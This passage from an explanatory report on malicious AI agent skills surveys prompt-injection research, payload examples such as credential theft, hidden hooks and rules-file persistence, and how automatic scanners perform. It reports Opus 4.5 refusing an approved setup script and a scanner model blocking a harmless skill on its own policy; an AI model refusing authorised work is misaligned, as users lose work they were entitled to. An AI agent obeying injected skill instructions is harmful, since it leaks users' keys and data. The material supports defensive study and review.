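A low score can also reflect limited capability rather than caution. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rates in the first three columns, but without a policy it completed only 64.8% of the users' legitimate tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5. The researchers also found that GPT-4 followed few injections largely because it could not take in the longer skill files, so it often missed the real instructions too.

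### Warnings and policies

Telling an agent that an act is prohibited usually helps, but the effect varies widely by model. The prohibition cut GPT-5.2's rate from 30.2% to 6.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, rose from 37.4% to 41.0%. The researchers wrote a separate policy for each injection. For the PowerPoint backup, the policy banned file transfers to unapproved destinations and required the agent to report them to a security officer. Most real policies are less specific, because an organisation usually can't write a rule for an attack it hasn't seen.

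When their standing instructions approved the backup, Gemini 3 Flash made it more often, as it should, but Opus 4.5's compliance rate unexpectedly fell from 26.6% to 1.4%. In one run, Opus set up a project for the user but refused to run the approved set-up script, calling the policy malicious content made to look authoritative. The researchers tried other wordings, but none reliably changed this behaviour.

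Schmotz and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness, since the model refused authorised work. The refusal was understandable, though, because an attacker who wants files sent to an unknown server could also write that the transfer is approved. The text alone doesn't establish who gave the approval, so a model needs some other way to check before acting on it.

An attacker can also weaken a warning through the skill's description, which appears in the system prompt. On average across three models, warned agents carried out 26.1% of context-dependent injections when the attacker controlled only the skill body, and 43.7% when the attacker could also add a sentence to the description. Agents with no warning and a clean description carried out 46.8%, so the added sentence cancelled most of the warning's benefit. Reviewers therefore have reason to read a skill's description as carefully as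 its body.

An instruction's position in the file also mattered. The team tried each of 36 obvious injections at five positions, and 61.1% succeeded at least once against GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with 19.4% against Opus 4.5. These figures are not directly comparable with the single-run results because the set of injections and the judging model were different. But an attacker with hundreds of near-identical skills on a registry gets many attempts, and the researchers did not tailor their injections to a particular model.

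All these results describe models from 2025, and Datadog's two results date from the first half of 2026. These findings may not hold for later models, which could be better or worse at recognising the same attacks. Users who rely on a model to refuse attacks need to test the model, program and settings they use.

### What the model never gets to judge

Models are less likely to refuse an attack hidden in a script, even when they decide whether to run the script. In Schmotz and colleagues' comparison, agents carried out 53.8% of context-dependent injections written directly in SKILL.md and 71.8% of those hidden in a script. For obvious injections, the rates were 53.7% and 62.8%. In many cases the model had not checked the script before running it.

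Reading the script may not be enough either. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes better-polymarket, a ClawHub skill with more than 460 lines of well-structured Python for looking up odds on a prediction market. Most of the code did what it claimed. But one function, whose name suggested harmless preparation, led through a second function to a command that gave the attacker live control of the machine. The program called the first function before reading the user's request, so an agent would have triggered the attack even if it ran the script only to display its help text, as a careful agent might do with an unfamiliar program.

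The output of such a script can fail to reveal an attack. A weather skill named rankaj retrieved a real forecast while sending the user's file of API keys to the attacker, so an agent that looked only at the result would see a correct forecast. Another weather skill, evilweather, put its attack in a command in SKILL.md, where the model could read it and refuse to run it. The command displayed the weather and then added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine.

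Hooks, like dynamic context commands, run without the model deciding to run them. Liu and colleagues found a skill that used Claude Code's hooks to monitor every tool call and send the results to outside servers. Once the program has registered such hooks, they leak the results of harmless tool calls even if the model refuses every suspicious request.

In other cases the model can read the instruction but lacks the fact that would make the instruction suspicious. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a financial advice skill that made the agent download a list of about 60 products before answering any question and always use the referral links in it. The publisher earned money from these links and could change the list without altering the skill. The information available to the model showed that the links were referrals, but not that researchers had already connected the site supplying them to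 earlier attacks.

A single mistake by the model can also affect later sessions. The publisher of a skill called devinism described it as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Its installer copied reminders into the personality and rules files that OpenClaw loads every time it starts. A model could refuse to run the installer, but if it agreed, or if the user ran the installer by hand, every later session would start with the publisher's text among the agent's standing instructions. VirusTotal warns that deleting the skill may leave that text in place, so cleaning up also means checking both files.

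## What distinguishes an injected payload from a legitimate automation step?

A reviewer who finds a worrying command in a skill has to judge whether someone meant it to harm the user, and whether it could cause harm even if no one did. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills into four groups on this basis.

| Intent | Could cause harm | No harm identified |
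|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

Harm affects a skill's label only when its author's intent is legitimate. A skill that tries to steal passwords is malicious even if the attacker's server went offline months ago. A skill is suspicious when a reviewer can't reliably tell what its author intended, for example because the skill contains unexplained hidden instructions. An injected payload makes a skill malicious, but an exploitable skill is labeled risky because its author means well.

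The command itself can look the same in all four groups. A line that reads an API key and sends it to a server could be a login or a theft. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp and found signs that about half could run shell commands. Its automated review judged only 206 malicious. Even if all 206 were in that half, they would make up less than 7% of it.

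A reviewer therefore needs evidence from around the command, and seven tests cover most of it. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how useful some of this evidence is. The researchers compared what 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry claimed to do with what their code and instructions did. A set of rules and Claude Opus 4.6 then classified about two-thirds of the mismatches by intent. The table gives the share of undeclared behaviour classified as hostile.

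| Undeclared behaviour | Classified as hostile |
|---|---|
| Instructions that override or control the agent | 96% |
| Obfuscated code | 90% |
| Downloading something and running it | 86% |
| Collecting data and sending it out | 58% |
| Using credentials | 56% |
| Using the network | 37% |
| Running a process | 12% |
| Reading or writing files | 10% |

Wu and colleagues did not have people check these intent labels. The classifier also took known attack sequences as one of its inputs, so the high figures for such sequences partly reflect its design. The ranking is more useful than the exact percentages. Most execution instructions run a process, which is usually innocent but can be suspicious because of the context.

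### Does the step fit the skill's purpose?

A step with no plausible role in a skill's task is strong evidence of an attack. For example, Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker control of the user's machine, which a calculator has no reason to do.

A step that the documentation merely omits is much weaker evidence, because honest developers often leave things out. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, and they argue that honest developers have no reason to hide functionality. But Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does in 80.0% of the skills they examined, and they attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversight. Their measure is broader than Liu's, since it includes permissions that a skill declares and never uses. Still, a reviewer who treated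 every mismatch as hostile would have to reject most of the registry.

Formal permission declarations don't help much either. Pandey and colleagues could read the frontmatter of 6,061 skills, and only 770 listed any tools. Of those, 59% understated what the skill could do.

A code execution instruction can fit a skill's apparent purpose and still be malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 hidden malicious skills, each pairing a harmless cover story with a covert payload. The largest group, 34 skills, put the payload in an installation step, which would look natural in almost any skill.

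### What data does it read, and who receives it?

Schmotz and colleagues analyze ambiguous instructions using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a transfer of information is proper depends on who sends what to whom, and under what conditions. A reviewer can use it to judge what a skill does with credentials. If the skill sends a credential to anyone other than the service that issued it, and the user hasn't asked for that, this is strong evidence of an attack.

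Evidence of an attack is much weaker if the reviewer knows only that the skill reads credentials and uses the network. Pandey and colleagues found signs of both in 397 skills, almost twice as many as they judged malicious. Yang and colleagues found that access to credentials or local data was the most common reason scanners wrongly blocked harmless skills. In 47% of the findings about such access, the skill was using a service normally, for example by logging in. In another 39%, it was handling data on the user's own machine.

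Liu and colleagues put more weight on the combination of harvesting credentials and sending data out. In their collection, 58 of the 157 malicious skills did both, more than chance would predict, and they read this as a sign of intent. But they compared malicious skills only with one another, so their comparison can't show how often legitimate skills do both.

The recipient therefore matters more than the combination, and a reviewer has to check who controls the address. A workflow skill called Flow Nexus searched the folders that hold login keys, collected credentials and sent them to what it called an "analytics" service. The label made the transfer sound routine, but no analytics service needs a user's login keys. Wu and colleagues' automated system can't tell a skill's own service from any other server, because it records that data leaves the machine but not where it goes.

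Even sharing a credential can be legitimate. A user who connects a deployment service to GitHub may have to give the service a GitHub token. The user chose that service and knows what it is for, and a reviewer can look for evidence of both.

### Can a reviewer see the code, and will it stay the same?

A reviewer can read a script bundled with a skill, but not code that the skill downloads after the review. For example, the heartbeat skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ran every few hours without supervision and fetched new versions of its own instructions from Moltbook's server. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that Moltbook's operator could have redirected every user's agent at any time without review.

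They don't claim that the operator did so, and automatic updates are normal in honest software. Of the 3,984 skills they analysed, 2.9% loaded code or instructions from outside addresses. The rate was about seven times as high, at 21%, among the 76 skills they confirmed as malicious. But only about 16 of the roughly 115 skills that loaded outside content were confirmed attacks.

Changeable code is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, though it limits what any review can establish. If a skill downloads a program and runs it immediately, the reviewer can't tell what data the program reads or who receives it, and must rely more on the other tests. Yang and colleagues recommend treating such gaps as uncertainty, not as proof of an attack.

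The mildest form of the problem is a dependency without a fixed version number. Pandey and colleagues found at least one in 2,830 (99%) of the 2,871 skills that declared any dependencies. Checking for unfixed versions therefore can't separate attackers from anyone else.

### Does the skill hide anything from the user?

An instruction to deceive the user is the strongest single sign of an attack, because an honest author rarely needs an agent to hide an action from the user it works for. Liu and colleagues counted 20 such instructions in their collection, along with 33 cases of coercive language. One skill was disguised as a tool for making AI more truthful and described its activation as mandatory and "unbypassable".

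A skill may tell the agent not to show an API key in the conversation. This common instruction is innocent because it hides the key's value to protect the user, who still knows that the skill is using the key. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list displaying keys as bad practice.

A reviewer who sees invisible characters in a skill needs to find a hidden instruction before calling it an attack. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a list of 19 ways to attack through skills, includes characters that people can't see but a model can read. However, invisible characters can also get into a file by accident, for instance when an author copies text from a web page. Yang and colleagues found four cases in which scanners had blocked a harmless skill because of invisible spaces that hid nothing.

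An attacker can also hide a payload by making it run only under certain conditions. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection downloaded a second program only when people were less likely to notice. But a careful deployment skill also checks which machine it is on, so that it doesn't damage a live system. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether a condition is meant to prevent accidents or avoid detection.

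The absence of concealment is weak evidence that a skill is legitimate. Only 15 of the 157 malicious skills had obfuscated code, and Clawsights, the leaderboard skill that uploaded users' GitHub tokens, listed the upload among its steps.

### Does it ask for more access than the task needs?

A request for excessive permissions usually isn't a sign of an attack. Liu and colleagues classed only four of the 632 vulnerabilities in their malicious skills as excessive permissions. A skill already runs with the user's privileges, so an attacker seldom has to ask for more. Honest authors often request too much, as in Anthropic's pr-summary example. Wu and colleagues also found many skills that declared permissions they never used, probably because their authors had copied a template.

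Broad access better separates risky skills from benign ones. Pandey and colleagues scored each skill's exposure, meaning how much damage it could do given what it can reach and how independently it acts. Of the 1,621 skills at the top two levels, 1,306 had a benign verdict. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts in full and found no missed attacks, so most of the 1,306 are probably legitimate skills that could do a lot of damage if something went wrong.

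Excess access matters more when it removes a safeguard, as the blanket approval of shell commands did in Datadog's rewritten version of Clawsights.

### Who added the instruction, and when?

Some skills are hostile from the start. The ClawHavoc skills were made to deliver malware and had no earlier, clean version worth recovering. When someone has instead added a payload to an honest skill, the file's history is some of the best evidence. Someone reading all 487 lines of the PowerPoint skill with the false backup step could easily miss the three added lines, but comparing the file with the original shows them immediately.

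That skill was a copy published under another name, so anyone who installed the original was safe. An attacker who changes a skill in place, by taking over the author's account or overwriting the file on a user's machine, reaches people who already trust it. In both cases the original author is innocent, and users can go back to the earlier version.

A late addition by itself is only weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate skills change often. A company may add a real backup step to a public skill before giving the skill to its staff. Claude Code can write commands into a project's skills after working out how to start an application. A late addition is strong evidence when it comes from someone with no role in the project and is unrelated to the rest of the skill.

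Labels and popularity are poor substitutes for this history. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that anyone can describe a skill as "verified" or "official". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious skills with significant download counts, and attackers can inflate those counts. In Pandey and colleagues' data, the share of skills with signs of a threat showed no trend with popularity on skillsmp. On ClawHub, that share was lower among the most downloaded skills, but still 2.0%.

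### Can outside input reach it?

Many useful skills must read text written by strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetched such content, as did 9% of the hundred most used skills on skills.sh. An attacker who controls the content can try to steer the agent without changing the skill. The danger is greatest when the agent can also read private data and send data out. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills, about one in ten, that met all three conditions, though they observed no leaks.

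An opening like the one in pr-summary makes a skill risky but is almost no evidence of its author's intent. A reviewer also has to check that the opening is real. Yang and colleagues report that when scanners wrongly blocked harmless skills over code that looked exploitable, 54% of the findings concerned operations that used only local input, and only 1% involved input that an attacker could control. Most of the others were misreadings, such as treating an example in the documentation as a command.

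*Injecting the Injected* describes a realistic opening for an attack in a skill called triage-advisory, which a security team might write to rate newly reported software flaws. The user supplies an advisory's URL, and a dynamic context command downloads the page and inserts it into the skill body. The body also contains a warning to the model to treat the page as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it.

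This skill warns the model about prompt injection, but the warning can't protect the shell because the command runs before the model reads the warning. According to the article, Claude Code puts the user's text into the command without checking that it is only a web address. Extra text can change what the command does, and the article explains how an attacker could use this to replace another skill on the same machine with a hostile one.

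An attacker doesn't need access to the user's keyboard. The article's author found that Claude itself could pass on the harmful text when asked in plain English to triage an advisory. Claude refused one version of the request but accepted another with the same effect. So a crafted link in an email or support ticket might be enough if the user or the agent passes it to the skill.

In Yang and colleagues' grid, triage-advisory is risky. Its author means no harm, so the remedy is to repair it:

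- The skill can check that the argument has the expected form before the shell receives it.
- The author can set `disable-model-invocation`, which stops Claude from starting the skill with text it found somewhere. A user could still paste in a harmful address.
- The author can narrow the permissions, which currently pre-approve any use of the download command.
- The skill can leave the download to an ordinary tool call, so that the model reads the warning and sees the address first.

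Even after these repairs, the downloaded page could contain instructions for the model. The warning helps against those, although models don't always obey such warnings. The skill that the attacker overwrote, by contrast, now contains an injected payload and is malicious, even though its original author did nothing wrong.

### Three pairs that look alike

The Clawcall skill makes phone calls for its user, for example to book a table. Yang and colleagues report that a scanner blocked it for sending its API key to the ClawCall service. Clawsights also sent a credential to its own server, so a rule that flags a credential followed by an upload would match both skills.

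ClawCall and Clawsights differ in whether the service receiving the credential had issued it. ClawCall received a key that it had issued itself, and most online services recognise customers by such a key. Clawsights received a token that GitHub had issued, which gave far more access than a leaderboard needs. Concealment doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Clawsights listed its upload openly. Whether the upload fits the skill's purpose doesn't distinguish them either, at least at first glance, because both uploads had a plausible reason.

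SDKMAN is a widely used tool for installing Java and related software. Its official installation command downloads a script and runs it immediately. A scanner flagged a skill for using this command, because someone could compromise the download source. The lost-bitcoin skill used the same trick as ClawHavoc and told users that its analysis required a helper program.

A reviewer can't see the final code in either skill, and both downloads can change, but the official installer and the malware differ in their source. Anyone can compare the installer's command with the one on SDKMAN's own website, and the tool has a known use that doesn't depend on the skill. Nothing outside the skill supported the lost-bitcoin helper, and searching for old bitcoins doesn't explain why an agent would need it.

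The Windows version of the helper came in a password-protected archive, and the skill printed the password beside the link. A public password doesn't keep the contents private, but it can stop antivirus software from scanning them. SDKMAN's command still carries some risk because an attacker could compromise the official server, which is a reason to be cautious about the download but not evidence against the skill's author.

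One harmless skill in Yang and colleagues' study told the agent "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", which a scanner took for an attempt to get around permission checks. The email skill that secretly copied messages to an attacker also told the agent not to ask permission.

In the first skill, the user has started a job with several stages, and the author doesn't want it to stop between them. The permission covers only moving to the next stage. In the email skill, it covers sending the user's private messages to a stranger, which no user would expect from an email tool. That skill also told the agent not to mention the extra recipient. An author who wants to save the user a click doesn't need that instruction, because the agent could report what it did afterwards.

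The pipeline instruction could still be unwise. If phase 3 deleted files or published something, a reviewer would have good reason to restore the question. The skill would then be risky, even though the author's intent could still be legitimate.

### How often do experts agree?

Liu and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of the skills they judged, but this shows only that two members of one team applied the same standard. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the 157 skills that this process had labelled malicious, a collection they call MalWild. They confirmed 95 as malicious and classed 34 as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious.

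They also reviewed 193 skills that another benchmark, MalSkillBench, had collected from public registries and labelled malicious. They confirmed 148 as malicious, classed 19 as benign and put the other 26 in the two middle groups. Across both sets, they rejected the "malicious" label for 107 of 350 skills, or 31%.

The two teams' definitions are similar, since both require intent. The teams may differ more in how much evidence they require. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill if both reviewers rated it at least "probable". Yang and colleagues have a separate group for skills whose intent they can't reliably determine, so a probable attack under the first standard could be only suspicious under the second. Yang and colleagues' labels are also judgments and aren't automatically more correct. But the teams still disagreed even though both had people read the skills.

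Tools for testing a network's defences cause a different kind of disagreement, because they contain real attack code that their users want. Pandey and colleagues count such tools as a threat when they are published as skills, and they make up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat in that study. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that whether a registry should host them is a policy question. Yang and colleagues do not treat attack code for security testing as an attack in itself. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a large collection of labelled skills, has a separate category for harmful or dual-use cases. Counts of malicious skills can therefore differ substantially even when researchers agree on what each skill does.

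*MaliciousSkillBench* also labels doubtful cases separately. Of its 182,699 records, it labels 8,779 malicious and more than three times as many, 29,840, uncertain. Many of the uncertain records come from unconfirmed scanner warnings, which often don't hold up under human review. In *MalSkills* (2026), reviewers confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that a scanner had flagged.

Wrong labels can harm honest authors. If Yang and colleagues' labels are right, 34 of the 157 skills that the registries removed were harmless.

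## How accurately do automatic scanners make the distinction?

Registries receive more skills than people can read, so several of them run automatic scanners and show the results to users. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published audit reports and found that skillspector, a scanner from NVIDIA, advised against installing 45.8% of about 84,500 skills. Koi counted only 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious during the ClawHavoc uploads, so many of skillspector's warnings are probably about skills that are harmless, or risky but not malicious.

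### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Suppose a scanner checks 10 malicious skills and 90 harmless ones. It blocks 8 of the malicious skills and 9 of the harmless ones.

- **Recall** is the share of malicious skills that the scanner blocks: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless skills that it blocks: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked skills that are malicious: 8 of 17, or 47%.

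Recall and the false positive rate mean little separately, because a scanner can get perfect recall by blocking every skill or avoid all false positives by blocking none. Precision also depends on how common malicious skills are, so a figure measured on a test set doesn't apply to a registry. Some studies combine precision and recall into a single score from 0 to 1, called F1.

### How scanners reach a verdict

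A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for predefined patterns. ClawHub's own engine, which Yang and colleagues call ClawHub-Mod, has rules for behaviour such as credential theft. It assigns each match a severity and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. An independent program, skillscan-security, also looks for combinations of behaviours, such as reading a secret and contacting a server. Rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they detect only what their writers anticipated.

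Hybrid scanners add a language model to the rules. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt, asks the model for security findings, and merges them with the findings from the rules. A single finding rated high or critical blocks the skill. The model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones but can't remove any, so false alarms from the rules always remain in the results.

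In skillspector the model has more influence. Three model-based checks examine each file. A second pass then reviews every finding, including those from the rules, and keeps only the ones it can confirm. The scanner adds up the severity scores and blocks the skill if the total is high enough. The second pass can remove false alarms, but it can also remove correct findings.

An agentic scanner gives a model tools for reading and searching files and lets it decide what to examine. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has separate stages for gathering context, comparing the code with the description in SKILL.md, and reviewing the findings. The other agentic scanner in the study, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill that instructs a coding agent to read every file, assess the permissions and give a verdict. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code with web access and command execution switched off.

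### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues tested these six scanners on seven datasets. Two of the datasets contain real skills from public registries, and the other five are synthetic, with attacks that researchers constructed. The paper's tables list 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, or 1,477 in total. The abstract gives the total as 1,147, which is probably an error, because the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts also add up to 1,477.

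The test leaves out the 54 real skills that the team labelled risky or suspicious, because the scanners don't distinguish those groups. The results therefore don't show how scanners treat an exploitable skill or one whose author's intent is unclear.

The four scanners that use a language model each ran with three different models. Each cell in the table shows the share of malicious skills the scanner missed, followed by the share of benign skills it blocked.

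| Scanner | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With DeepSeek-V4 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 92.6% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| skill-scanner | 63.9% / 12.0% | 4.9% / 17.8% | 5.9% / 17.6% | 11.9% / 16.6% |
| skillspector | 48.0% / 17.3% | 31.3% / 7.0% | 14.2% / 10.3% | 5.8% / 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | – | 7.0% / 6.3% | 7.6% / 7.1% | 5.4% / 30.8% |
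| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 12.5% / 13.6% | 20.2% / 7.3% | 13.9% / 8.5% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best balance, missing 62 malicious skills and blocking 37 benign ones. With the same model, skill-scanner missed only 43 malicious skills but blocked 105 benign ones. None of the registries in the study uses skill-vetter.

ClawHub-Mod never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones, or 7.4%. The recall figures for each dataset imply that 61 of those 66 came from a single set of real skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger collection behind that set, in which 86.3% of the skills used a false prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. ClawHub's rules probably suit the campaign the registry had already seen. ClawHub also runs skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard, so it doesn't depend on these rules alone.

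Adding a model to the rules raised recall for both hybrid scanners, but the effect on false positives depended on the design. Skill-scanner's false positive rate could only rise, because its model can't overrule the rules. With Qwen3.6, skillspector's second pass cut the false positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0%, but skillspector still missed almost a third of the attacks.

A more expensive model was not always better. Skill-vetter had slightly higher recall with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6, but it blocked almost five times as many benign skills. Scanning a skill cost about 51 cents with GPT-5.4 and about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6. At those rates, scanning the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues crawled would cost roughly $43,000 with GPT-5.4 and $100 with Qwen3.6.

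AI-Infra-Guard gives a safety score without a verdict, so the researchers counted a score of 60 or less as a block. A different cut-off would change both of its error rates.

### Why scanners block harmless skills

For each wrongly blocked skill, the team examined up to three of the findings behind the decision, 2,790 in all, and sorted them by cause.

| What the scanner objected to | Share of findings |
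|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% |
| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% |
| Text that resembles prompt injection | 10% |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% |
| Content that the scanner could not inspect | 6% |
| Other causes | 7% |

In the largest group of mistakes, scanners detected a sensitive operation but did not adequately assess whether the skill needed it. The phone-call skill that sent ClawCall its own API key is one example. Correcting such a mistake requires judgment, because the scanner described the operation accurately and was wrong only about its purpose.

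Other false alarms are plain errors. One scanner mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for dynamic code execution. Another reported that a skill had not declared its use of Bash, although the skill's frontmatter allowed Python commands through Bash. The scanner's rule recognised only an exact match for the tool's name. Coincidental matches, such as the word "system" or "policy" in an unrelated sense, produced 40% of the findings about text that resembles prompt injection.

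A scanner's design also affects which mistakes it makes. The model-assisted version of skillspector separately checks for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it does, and produced 231 of the 345 findings in that category. Wu and colleagues found that such mismatches are extremely common in honest skills.

Models can also apply their own safety policies instead of judging whether a skill is malicious. With GPT-5.4, skillspector flagged a trading skill because it lacked risk warnings and did not ask for confirmation before live trades. These omissions might be a good reason to improve the skill, but they don't suggest that its author meant to harm anyone.

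The percentages in the table are specific to this test. They pool all the scanners and models, so a setting with many false positives counts for more. GPT-5.4 accounted for 182 of skill-vetter's 261 wrong blocks.

### Why scanners miss attacks

Rules and models tend to miss attacks for different reasons. The four scanners with a rules-only setting missed attacks 1,935 times in that setting. In 58% of these cases, no rule covered the behaviour or the relevant rule failed to match it. For example, the evilweather skill added a login key to a machine, and skill-scanner had no rule for that, although skillspector did.

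In another 25%, the attack was written as prose. For example, the lost-bitcoin skill's request to install a helper program contained no command for a rule to match. On OASB, a synthetic dataset of attacks written in natural language, skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with its rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added.

In most of the remaining cases, a rule detected the malicious behaviour but gave it too low a severity to block the skill. Raising the severity would block harmless skills too. For example, one skillscan-security warning, for undeclared network access, appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones.

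Scanners that use a model usually find the payload. In 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, they had reported the malicious content at some stage but then graded it low, filtered it out or dismissed it. (These percentages exclude a few skills found to be mislabeled.) A person reading the full findings might have caught many of the attacks that the scanners missed.

In 151 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter recognised the payload but did not block the skill. In 92 of these, the model excused the instructions because the skill contained no executable code to carry them out. That reasoning fails when a skill tells a user or agent to fetch the code from elsewhere. In 19 other cases, the model advised users to fix the problem before installing the skill, but did not block it. One of these skills had a hook that downloaded and ran unverified code.

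AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a finding about the payload in 324 of its 412 misses. In 120 cases it treated the problem as outside its scope, for example by classifying instructions to bias company valuations as a compliance issue. In one case it dismissed a prompt injection because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions, even though a scanner is supposed to determine whether that text should be trusted.

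Skill-scanner and its models failed to report the payload at all in 66 cases. In 39 of those, the instructions were too long for the scanner to include in the model's prompt. A skill can therefore pass a scan even though the scanner checked only part of it.

### The same skill can get different verdicts

A scanner that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same skill, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Yang and colleagues ran the four model-based scanners three times on the same skills, using Qwen3.6 with the same settings each time. The table shows the share of skills whose verdict varied across the three runs.

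| Scanner | MalWild (real skills) | MalSkillBench (real skills) | Five synthetic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 2.4% | 1.2–6.3% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 10.2% | 2.5–11.0% |
| skillspector | 57.4% | 42.2% | 11.7–39.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 31.9% | 11.2–24.4% |

Liu and colleagues had labelled the benign skills in MalWild as malicious, so frequent changes of verdict are less surprising there than for ordinary skills. Still, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on almost two-thirds of the set, so its decision on a difficult skill depends heavily on chance.

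Most of the F1 scores hardly changed between runs even though verdicts on individual skills did, because a scanner that newly missed one attack often caught another it had missed before. A registry that scans each skill once would record whichever verdict that run produced.

The most consistent scanner was skill-scanner, probably because its rules return the same findings every time and the model can't remove them. Even so, its official documentation reports that 14% of skills received different verdicts across five runs at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness.

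### Revising the prompt

Because so many errors came from misjudging findings, Yang and colleagues tried adding two instructions to skill-vetter. The first told the model not to dismiss an attack it had identified merely because the skill contained no code, the harm would come later, or someone could remove the bad part. The second told it not to reject a skill for a vulnerability, a vague description or missing code unless there was evidence of actual harm.

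They tested the original and revised versions on 300 new skills from each of two benchmarks, MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, half of them malicious. They also tested on a third benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, which they had not used in the error analysis. Each version ran three times with each of the three models.

False positives fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the ninth. The largest improvement was for GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench, where it wrongly blocked an average of 8.7 out of 150 skills, down from 66.3. Its missed attacks also fell, from 10.7 to 6.3. Much of GPT-5.4's poor performance in the main test may therefore have come from the instructions.

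The unfamiliar benchmark, which contains 154 malicious skills, was much harder. GPT-5.4 missed an average of 52.3 of them with the original prompt and 32.3, or about 21%, with the revised one. Qwen3.6, the best model for skill-vetter in the main test, missed an average of 109.3 with the original prompt and 114.3, or about 74%, with the revised one.

### Newer detectors

Detectors can also learn from labelled skills instead of relying on rules or prompts. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small, two-billion-parameter model to score how well the text of SKILL.md supports the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious." They wanted to catch 99% of attacks and send every skill that scored above a threshold to a person, so they accepted more false positives than would be acceptable if skills were blocked automatically.

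The labelled skills came from *MaliciousSkillBench*, which offers several ways to divide them into training and test sets. One puts related attacks in the same set, so every attack family in the test set is new to the detector. Another withholds whole sources, so both the malicious and benign skills in the test set come from collections absent from training.

| Test | Malicious / benign skills | Recall at the default threshold | False positives at the default threshold | False positives at 99% recall |
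|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack families | 1,500 / 447 | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| New sources | 839 / 545 | 97.3% | 36.0% | 50.5% |

SkillScreen detected new attacks well but often flagged benign skills from unfamiliar sources. In the first test, the benign skills came from the same sources as those in training, so 3.3% is a favourable figure. With thresholds the researchers set in advance for 99% recall, it flagged 56–64% of the benign skills from new sources.

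SkillScreen did not distinguish harmless from malicious skills in one source, whose creator had generated both from a template and changed only the commands. A harmless version might check free disk space where the malicious one deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5, which the researchers prompted to judge the same files, read the commands and flagged none of the harmless skills.

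GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness in the test with new attack families, wrongly flagging only 0.7% of benign skills but missing 27.9% of the attacks. To catch 99% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 91.1% of the benign skills. That figure is so high partly because the prompted models' probabilities took only 13 to 60 distinct values, which left few thresholds to choose from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of obtaining a score could do better.

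The main version of SkillScreen doesn't read bundled scripts. In a sample of malicious skills, moving the evidence from SKILL.md into a script reduced recall at the default threshold from 96.6% to 67.5%. The researchers also built a version that reads the supporting files.

Locate-and-Judge, the detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, makes nearly the opposite trade-off and is designed to raise very few false alarms. A small language model first reads the whole skill, and the detector measures how much of the model's attention goes to each section, on the assumption that an injected instruction can't work unless the model attends to it. A larger model then judges only the five highest-ranked sections.

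The researchers divided 762 skills, some with attacks inserted, into separate sets for training a comparison model, choosing thresholds and testing. In the test set, Locate-and-Judge flagged none of the 120 benign skills but caught only 11 of the 21 malicious ones, a recall of 52.4%. The malicious section was among the five top-ranked sections in about 18 of the 21, so most of the misses came from the larger model's judgment. The recall figure is only approximate because the test included just 21 attacks.

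The same system then scanned 134,934 skills from three registries, at an estimated cost of $34 for the larger model. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. They judged 27 to be false alarms and 80 to be offensive security tools, and they could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. It would fall to 47% if all the disputed skills were also false alarms.

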